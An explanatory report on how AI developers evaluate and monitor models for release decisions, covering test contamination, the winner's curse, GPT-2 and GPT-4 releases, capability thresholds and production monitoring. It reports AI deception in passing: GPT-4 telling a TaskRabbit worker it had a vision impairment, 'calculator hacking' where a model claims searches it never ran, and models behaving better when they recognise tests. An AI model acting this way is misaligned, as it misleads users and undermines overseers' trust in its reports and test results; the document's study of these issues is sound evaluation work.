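# Layered evaluation and monitoring for release decisions on AI models

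## Release decisions and the evidence behind them

A release decision is the choice to give an AI model to a wider group of people, hold it back, or withdraw it. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that produce text and increasingly carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They use billions of numerical parameters, called weights, which are set during training. Developers face a release decision with every new version, and the version under consideration is called the candidate model. The evidence is always limited, because a developer can test a candidate on thousands of questions, but after release millions of people will bring it requests that nobody wrote down in advance.

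### What a developer decides

A developer may release a model to its own staff, a few vetted companies, every subscriber, or anyone who wants to download it. It can also add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking users' identities, and limiting how much one account can do. When test results are inconclusive, the developer therefore has options besides releasing the model without restrictions or withholding it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

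Much then depends on whether the developer can undo the release. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can watch how people use it, close an account, tighten a filter, or return everyone to the earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused its own staff's use of a new model for long-running tasks after incidents that its tests had missed. It rebuilt the safeguards and turned the observed failures into new tests. A rollback restores the old model, but it cannot undo what people have already done on the new model's advice.

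In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The developer also cannot monitor downloaded copies or force anyone to install a corrected version. The released model keeps its refusal training, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and a skilled team that removes it can share the modified model with people who could not have removed it themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test, before release, what a well-resourced attacker could get an open-weight model to do after further training, and to block release at a lower level of dangerous ability than they would for a hosted model.

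In a staged release, a developer releases a model to successively larger groups, with a decision between stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access. It published the full weights, which is irreversible, only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

### Five kinds of evidence

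Before release, most evidence comes from offline evaluations. The developer runs the model outside live use, on fixed or generated inputs, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the responses.

A private evaluation is a test whose owner does not publish the questions, such as 300 tax questions that a developer's accountants wrote and keep on an internal server. A held-out evaluation is one whose content the developer has not used to train the model or to choose between its versions, such as a set of coding tasks that the team does not use until it has chosen a release candidate. A dynamic evaluation is one whose content changes, such as a quiz on the past month's news with new questions every month.

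Production traffic is the real conversations and tasks that a model handles after release. Production monitoring is the review of that traffic, by people or software, to find and count misbehaviour. For example, a program might scan a random sample of the previous day's conversations and flag every reply that gave out a private address. User feedback is what users report or reveal about a model, such as a thumbs-down rating or an angry email about a refund policy that the assistant made up.

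"Private", "held-out" and "dynamic" describe separate properties of a test, though each is easily taken to mean that the test is trustworthy. Privacy concerns who can read the questions, while whether a test is held out depends on how the developer has used it. A monthly news quiz can be dynamic and entirely public. A generator of fresh arithmetic problems is also dynamic, but its problems are hardly held out if the developer used the same generator for training.

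The most confusing combination is a test that is private but no longer held out. Suppose the team with the 300 secret tax questions runs them on 20 versions of its model and picks the best scorer, and that every version would, in the long run, answer 70% of such questions correctly. Luck alone will typically move a score two or three points above or below 70%, and the top score of the 20 will average about 75% if the versions make their mistakes independently. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which shrinks the effect. The winning score is still too high, even though no question has leaked, and statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between which candidate did best on these questions and how well the chosen one will do on new ones. Once the questions guide the choice, the winning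 score is no longer a reliable estimate of performance on new questions.

How much tuning on the test set matters in practice is less clear than textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models, small by current standards, on five standard tasks, and picked training settings using either a separate validation set or the test set itself. Using the test set inflated scores on every task, though often by little compared with other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed when all of them were tuned this way. That is reassuring for a team that only wants to know which of two versions is better. But a release decision often depends on an absolute rate, such as whether a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. A developer that picks the version with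 the fewest failures on a safety test, and then reports that count, will tend to understate the risk.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer can mistakenly release a model that does harm, or withhold one that would have been safe. Harm from a release falls first on users, and often on people who never used the model, such as the target of a scam message it helped write. The developer pays later and only in part, through lawsuits or lost customers.

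The harm from withholding a model is harder to find, because nobody files a complaint about help they never received. Tse and colleagues list several groups that gain from open weights, including organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and security teams that need to adapt a model for defence. Withholding also hurts the developer directly, since a competitor may ship first. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that competition pushes companies to put quick deployment ahead of careful evaluation. If this is right, developers feel the effects of wrongly withholding a model more than those of wrongly releasing one, even though wrongly withholding does less damage to outsiders.

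Refusing an update is not automatically the safe choice, as Chen and Li (2026) illustrate on a small scale in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. They took language models for which some updates improved performance and others damaged it, and compared a statistical test for accepting updates with two fixed policies, always updating and never updating. On a task of producing the right grammatical form of a word, always updating was 1.92 percentage points less accurate than the test, and never updating was 4.51 points less accurate. On sorting bank customers' queries, always updating was the worse policy, at 16.80 points below the test compared with 5.37 for never updating. Which policy does more damage depends on how many of the updates are bad and how bad they are, which a developer does not know beforehand.

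Governments face a similar problem when they write rules. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

A developer that withholds a model can reverse that decision a week later, having lost only time. If it releases a hosted model by mistake, it can roll the release back and limit the damage to the days before rollback. It cannot recall open weights, so the same doubt ought to count more heavily against releasing them. A stricter bar makes mistaken releases rarer but also leads developers to withhold more models that they should have released. Developers need better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

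### How a test can mislead

Tests mislead in four main ways: they cover too little, the model has already seen them, their inputs are unlike real use, or the model recognises them as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI treat limited coverage, unrepresentative inputs and models recognising tests as the central weaknesses of current pre-release safety tests.

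Test writers can only test for failures that someone has thought of, and even a large test can miss a rare failure. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a test of a million conversations.

Private and dynamic tests are designed to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score at least partly measures memory and usually overstates the model's ability.

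Test inputs that differ from real use can push a result in either direction. OpenAI builds one of its regular safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards), OpenAI warns that error rates on this test do not represent average traffic. Such hard cases help find weak spots but are a poor basis for forecasting. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe responses to the test's questions about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. But Williams and colleagues found that the rate of such responses in real ChatGPT conversations fell between the same two models, from about 35 to about 20 per 100,000.

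Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when tested, its results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that such recognition has become more common. Keeping tests private does not solve the problem, because a model can still recognize that it is being tested.

Evidence from real use avoids most of these problems because it comes from the inputs that matter. Its main drawback is that it arrives only after release. If a model gives one harmful reply in 100,000 and produces ten million replies a day, users will receive about 100 harmful replies on the first day, possibly before anyone has started measuring them. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the short timelines after release rule out full retraining, which leaves quicker and more partial fixes.

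However, evidence of what one model's users experienced is still useful for the release decision on its successor. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists lessons from other deployed models, post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments, along with evaluations and expert advice.

### One fault, from test to complaint

Suppose a user asks an assistant with a web-search tool for the current interest rate on a savings account. The assistant gives a figure and says it looked this up, but it never ran the search.

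OpenAI's products have shown a fault similar to this one. Starting with GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking" and measured 11 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4.

An ordinary question-and-answer test would probably miss such a fault, even if the test is private or held out. If the grader looks only at the final answer and the model remembers the right figure, the reply gets full marks. The grader needs the tool log, which records what the assistant actually ran. Even with the log, a test of 500 typical conversations has only about a 16% chance of containing at least one case at GPT-5.4's rate. A dynamic test with questions about last week's events is better at catching a skipped search, because the model cannot have memorised the answers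 and will tend to get them wrong.

The developer can also test for the fault before release. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI tested the new reasoning model with a broken browsing tool and classified 11% of its responses as deceptive, against 61% for its predecessor, o3. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also trained the model on tasks with disabled tools, so the test resembled the training. A team that relied on this test would have seen the improvement but had no warning of calculator hacking, which involves a working tool.

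Another pre-release method is deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real past conversations using the candidate model. Williams and colleagues conclude that an automated audit of these replays would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. Predicting its frequency was harder. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the real rate.

Once the model is live, production monitoring could find the fault within days if someone has set the grader to compare replies with tool logs. At GPT-5.4's rate, a sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 35 cases. The grader will also make mistakes. When OpenAI ran a monitor over the written reasoning of a near-final GPT-5, on conversations that resembled production traffic, the monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses for some form of deception. On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81%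 of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. Those figures may not apply to a much rarer fault, where even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones.

Users can't easily report this fault because they see the reply but usually not the log. They have no reason to complain unless the interest rate is wrong, and then they will complain about the rate, perhaps weeks later. Someone at the developer must then trace the error back to the search that never ran. When users run downloaded weights, the developer has no log to check, and such a complaint may be the only evidence of the fault it ever receives.

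## 2019 to 2023: staged release, public benchmarks and capability thresholds

In 2019 OpenAI based its decision on whether to release a large language model partly on how people used smaller versions. Over the next four years researchers built harder tests as models improved, and two leading developers promised to hold back any model that proved too dangerous for their safeguards.

### GPT-2 in four stages

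In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for a page or more in the same style, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because people might use it to write fake news articles, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. The company published a much smaller version instead, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

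That first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, when it first adopted the term "staged release", followed by one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the original decision was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so its safeguard was to learn from each model before publishing the next larger one. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They saw nobody writing code for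 an attack. They acknowledged that this method could not reveal what state-backed groups were doing, though such groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse the model.

OpenAI also shared the larger versions with research partners before publishing them. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. Stories from the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, those from the 774-million version 6.72, and those from the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This is a reasonable argument about fake news, because a forger who already had the 774-million version, released in August, would gain little. It does not cover other uses, where a larger model might help more.

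Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, including jihadist and white supremacist, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. If one article in 100 is synthetic and the detector is wrong about 5% of articles of either kind, then among 10,000 articles it will catch 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About five in six of the articles it flags will therefore be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only about ten.

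OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and withholding the model was becoming less useful as others built similar ones. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, and other organisations released larger ones before November.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the delay had allowed time for risk analysis and, they hoped, for the public to adapt. But they found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication and called for a principled way to do it. In its August announcement, for example, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to publish the full model, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough.

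Another weakness was that the developer chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board should choose instead, since outside auditors may fear losing access if they share unflattering results. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later, while serious research on a system's social effects generally takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

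### Dynabench and the moving test

While OpenAI's partners studied what people might do with a model, researchers mostly relied on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure how capable models were. By 2021 these benchmarks were quickly losing their usefulness. The creators of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, had judged it beyond the reach of existing methods, but models reached its ceiling within a year. Yet models with better-than-human scores still failed on simple examples. One reason was that question writers left patterns in the data that a model could exploit. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, for instance, a model could often do well by reading only the second sentence.

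Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Dynabench* to replace fixed tests with rounds in which people write examples meant to make the best current model fail. For example, a worker might be given a passage saying that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, and asked to write a statement that follows from the passage but that the model will misclassify. The worker submits "Builders were at work on the bridge in 1925", and the model classifies it immediately. If the model gets the relation wrong, the worker explains what may have caused the error. Other people then check that the statement does follow from the passage, because the mistake may be the worker's. At the end of the round, researchers train a new model on the old data plus the new examples, and people write examples against that model in the next round.

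The early results showed how much the fixed tests had overstated the models' abilities. Models that scored above 90% on two older datasets of this sentence task could not exceed 50% on the second and third rounds of the adversarial version, where random guessing among three answers would score about 33%. The loop also produced better models. Trained analysts and researchers completed four rounds on hate speech detection, and the model's error rate fell. The last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. Without that separate check, the lower error rate could have meant only that the model had learned the tricks of a small group of writers.

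Dynabench therefore addressed two faults of fixed benchmarks. The test did not become obsolete when models mastered it, and if a shortcut worked in one round, people could attack it in the next. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later let people set up a new task of this kind with a short configuration file.

However, the method had gaps as a guide to release, and Kiela and colleagues raised several of them. Across their four tasks, between 33% and 44% of the examples that people submitted produced an error that others confirmed. These rates show how often models failed when people were trying to fool them, so they do not predict failure rates in ordinary use. People who are trying to fool a model also write unnaturally. In one question-answering experiment, a model trained only on such examples became worse at normal questions, although training on both kinds of data prevented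 this.

Progress could also be cyclical, because a new model may lose what an earlier one had learned if annotators concentrate on the latest weakness. Kiela and colleagues therefore advised scoring every model on all previous rounds and on good fixed tests. They planned to publish the data from every round and intended developers to train on it. Each example in the sentence task cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents in two earlier datasets, and they expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool.

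Dynabench handled tasks with a clear right answer, such as choosing a label or marking a phrase in a passage. This was its most serious limit for what came next, as Kiela and colleagues left open how to judge a model that writes freely.

### How OpenAI released GPT-4

GPT-4, a model of that open-ended kind, finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published as part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes the months in between.

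OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare, and many of them attacked GPT-4 to find flaws, a practice called red teaming. The company guessed where the risks were highest, had people probe those areas, and repeated the process as it added safeguards. In one comparison, red teamers researched questions about weapons with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. It also tended to give vague answers and make factual errors, especially in long, multi-step instructions. OpenAI noted that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what they looked for.

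OpenAI then used automated tests to track the problems it considered most serious. Its staff wrote prompts to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and similar content, and used classifiers and human reviewers to judge the replies. OpenAI reported that the released version of GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

OpenAI also used evidence from earlier releases. It collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as untrue and used them in training GPT-4. On an internal test of how well models avoid inventing facts about the world, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5. After release, OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers to look for misuse, and could warn, suspend or ban the people responsible.

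The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help, a more speculative danger. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. ARC still found the model ineffective at the overall task of copying itself and gathering resources on its own.

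That was less reassuring than it sounds, because ARC could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to train the final model further and repeat the work for a reliable judgment, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for this.

The company spent six months on safety work before the launch, partly because it feared setting off a race among developers. Forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying the launch another six months would help slow such a race.

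In an update for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) also described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify. OpenAI released GPT-4's ability to interpret images more slowly than the rest of the model. From March 2023, it gave early access to a small group that included Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people, and drew on the experience before a broad release (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages as successively larger models, but it staged GPT-4's release by feature.

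### From test results to thresholds

GPT-4's testers had found dangers, but there was no public rule for which findings should stop a release. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out how test results could govern such decisions. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to test whether a model had abilities that could cause extreme harm, such as hacking or helping to build weapons, and whether it tended to use them harmfully. They called the second kind of test an alignment evaluation.

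Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need very strong protection against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves well. They expected alignment to be the hardest thing to test, so this puts a heavy burden of proof on the developer. For example, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

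They also moved the first decision to before a large training run, when the developer would test smaller models for warning signs. During the run, the developer would test at regular intervals and could pause training. Release would be gradual, and the developer would keep reviewing the model afterwards, since users find new applications and updates change its behaviour.

Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might train a model to pass the tests, either by accident or to deceive an auditor, as Volkswagen did with car emissions. They therefore suggested keeping some evaluations private and held out. They also noted that a developer that never trains on the tests may still select for models that merely look safe if it abandons every model that fails them, which is another case of the winner's curse.

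A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which development or release requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2023) put one of the first threshold policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's central commitment as pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it can build them but cannot yet follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic credited ARC's evaluation team with originating the framework behind the policy.

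OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) named four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded each from low to critical. The table shows the main criteria for each level of weapons risk and what OpenAI would allow if a model remained at that level after safeguards.

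| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Release |
| Medium | Meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat | Release |
| High | Meaningfully helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps anyone at all create a known threat | Neither, except work to make it safer |

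OpenAI planned to test each model twice, first without safeguards and with further training to bring out its worst known abilities, then with safeguards. If a model scored "high" on weapons in the first test, OpenAI would have to tighten security against theft of the weights. It could then train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or offer it only to trusted users, and test again. A score of "medium" in that test would allow release. OpenAI would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind its models more than doubled.

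The advantage over the GPT-2 process is that the developer commits before it knows the result, and before it has customers waiting and a launch date to meet. But OpenAI still set the levels, ran the tests and made the decision. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, but leadership could decide without it, and the board could overrule leadership. OpenAI planned outside audits and called its levels speculative. Both companies have since rewritten their policies.

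A capability threshold is also only as reliable as the test for it. If ARC's trial of GPT-4 had been a threshold test, the model would have passed on the basis of experiments that OpenAI considered too limited for a reliable judgement.

### Testing first or learning from use

One belief during these years was that tests before release should determine whether a model is released. The best argument for it is that for some harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, learning from the first incident is too late. Monitoring is also poor at detecting the most skilled attackers, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Shevlane and colleagues added that even a small, restricted release of a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could be extremely dangerous.

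The other belief was that developers can learn things from gradual release that they cannot learn from tests. OpenAI told the summit that "there are also limits to what anyone can learn in a lab". GPT-3's history supports this. Many months after OpenAI introduced the model in 2020, researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. Tests before release could not have measured this ability because nobody yet knew how to bring it out. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on replies that ChatGPT users had flagged, examples it had only because people were already using the product.

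Testing before release works if the tests can bring out the dangerous ability, and the ARC trial shows how easily they may fail to. Learning from use works if early harm is small, visible and reversible, which describes a chatbot that invents a court case much better than one that helps someone cause a pandemic. It therefore makes sense to make release depend on tests for the gravest risks and to learn about the others from a cautious release, which was roughly OpenAI's position at the end of 2023. Its framework set thresholds for four kinds of catastrophe but none for everyday faults such as invented facts or flattery, so whether those faults should delay a release remained a matter of judgement.

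## From 2023: leaked test questions and the move to private and refreshed tests

The capability thresholds of 2023 made release depend on test results, but a test measures little if the model was trained on the answers. Most well-known tests were public, and developers train language models on text copied from much of the web. Widely discussed tests were more likely to end up in a new model's training data.

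### How questions leak

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Someone may post a test file on a code-hosting site, where a developer's web crawler later copies it. The same questions also appear in papers, tutorials and forum threads, often reworded and with the answers attached. If a test writer builds questions from public material, a model may have been trained on that material before the test existed. Private tests can leak too, because anyone who runs one on a hosted model has to send the questions to the developer's servers.

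Developers try to remove test questions before training. Usually they search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test, and delete the matches. This misses paraphrases and translations, so some developers also use software that compares meaning. Test writers can help by putting a canary string (a unique line of random characters) in every file. This works if copies keep the string and developers look for it.

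Outsiders rarely see the training data, so they have to infer contamination from the model's behavior. They can give the model the first few words of a question and see whether it recites the rest. They can measure how probable the model finds the exact text of the test, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. They can also write a new test as close as possible to the old one and see whether the score falls. This last method takes the most work but comes closest to measuring what a developer wants to know.

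### GSM1k, a twin for a public test

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. By June 2024 the top models answered more than 95% of its test questions correctly. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a matching private test, GSM1k, to find out how much of this was due to memorization (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

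A lower score on the new problems would prove nothing if they were harder than those in GSM8K, so the team, at the data company Scale AI, put most of its effort into matching the two sets. It showed human writers three GSM8K problems and asked them to write new ones that took the same number of steps, without using language models. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a quality review. The team then dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with big numbers.

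They also checked how closely the new problems matched the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

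Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models did worse, as did nearly all of Mistral's models. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new set.

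The leading developers may have cleaned their training data more carefully, or their models may have learned arithmetic so well that having seen the old problems no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models that were overfitted to the old test could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

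The team then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). One of the models with the largest drops, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had been trained on a few GSM8K problems but showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers might also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles the test, or by choosing the final version of a model according to its score. Filtering test questions out of the training data does not prevent either practice.

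### Newer questions and generated ones

Keeping test questions secret is the simplest remedy, but it is expensive because people have to write and check every question. Scale AI, for example, discarded 903 problems. Each use of the questions also risks leaking them.

Testers can instead use questions newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects programming contest problems and records when each was published. A tester who knows when a model's training data ends can score it only on later problems. The dates can also help reveal contamination. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones.

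LiveBench, by Colin White and colleagues (2024), extended the idea to other subjects, with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its creators planned to replace about a sixth of the questions every month. They first called the test "contamination-free" and later "contamination-limited", which is more accurate because new contest problems often resemble old ones.

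A model being considered for release is usually very recent, so the tester may have only a few weeks of newer questions. Suppose 50 problems have appeared since the training data ended, and the model can solve half of such problems. Its score will have a standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) of about 7 percentage points, which is too large to reliably tell a model that solves 50% of problems from one that solves 60%. Contest problems also vary in difficulty, so a lower score in June than in January may only mean that June's problems were harder.

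The easiest way to produce fresh questions is with a computer program. Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote published problems as code that fills in new numbers each time, and found that models did much worse on the new variants than on the originals. But Zhang and colleagues pointed out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the problems people could write. A model that has memorised the method for one template can pass every variant of it.

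### Who could see FrontierMath

A private test also has to be kept from the developers whose models it measures. This became a public dispute in January 2025 over FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The research organisation Epoch AI had announced the set in November 2024, and in December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems, far more than any earlier model.

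It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

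Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the problems. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, urged Epoch AI to get that in writing. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* objected that OpenAI could keep the promise and still benefit. For example, it could use the problems to check a second model that grades steps of reasoning, then use that grader to improve the main model. OpenAI researchers denied that the problems had guided o3's development at all, and nobody has shown otherwise.

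Epoch AI's remedy was a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI was still finishing this set in January, so it could not yet vouch for the o3 score. If OpenAI's models did much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout problems, the solutions had probably influenced the models.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports one such comparison. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On a harder set, it solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 it had never seen. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the difference on the harder set was the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI's earlier *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported the same pattern on the harder set for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved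 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it did not.

These results are mildly reassuring, but a holdout this small can detect only a large leak. If a model solves about half of the main set, its scores on the 237 problems and the 53 held-out problems must differ by about 15 points before luck is an unlikely explanation. The largest drop Zhang and colleagues found with GSM1k was 8 points. OpenAI also had the statements of the 53 problems, so it could in principle have worked out the solutions itself.

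A holdout does not protect against every shortcut either. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work.

### What a secret test gives away

A developer can learn from a secret test's scores without seeing the questions. *The Ladder* (2015), a paper by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt about machine-learning contests, describes an extreme way to do this. In one version, a contest has 400 secret yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 100 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The contestant reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then combines the 100 sheets by taking the most common answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 65%.

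The winner's curse is a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 80% of such questions correctly in the long run, and tests them all on the same 400 secret questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

The highest of ten independent scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true level, so the winner will score about 83.1% even though it is no better than the other nine. If the developer requires 82% for release, each version has about a one in six chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about four in five.

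If the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.75 because they make many of the same mistakes, the bias halves to about 1.5 points. The developer can remove the bias by testing the winner on 400 new questions not used to choose it, where its expected score is 80%.

New questions cost money, so statisticians have looked for ways to make one hidden set last longer. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It needs an open set of questions, which developers may study freely, and a hidden set of the same kind, which only a program can read.

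1. The owner of the test chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as 20 alarms.
2. A developer submits a version, and the program scores it on both sets.
3. The program compares the gap between the two scores with the threshold, adding a little random noise to the comparison.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, the program reports the open score. The developer learns that the version has not overfitted much, and almost nothing else about the hidden set.
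5. If the gap is above the threshold, the program reports the hidden score with some noise added, and deducts one alarm from the budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the owner retires the hidden set.

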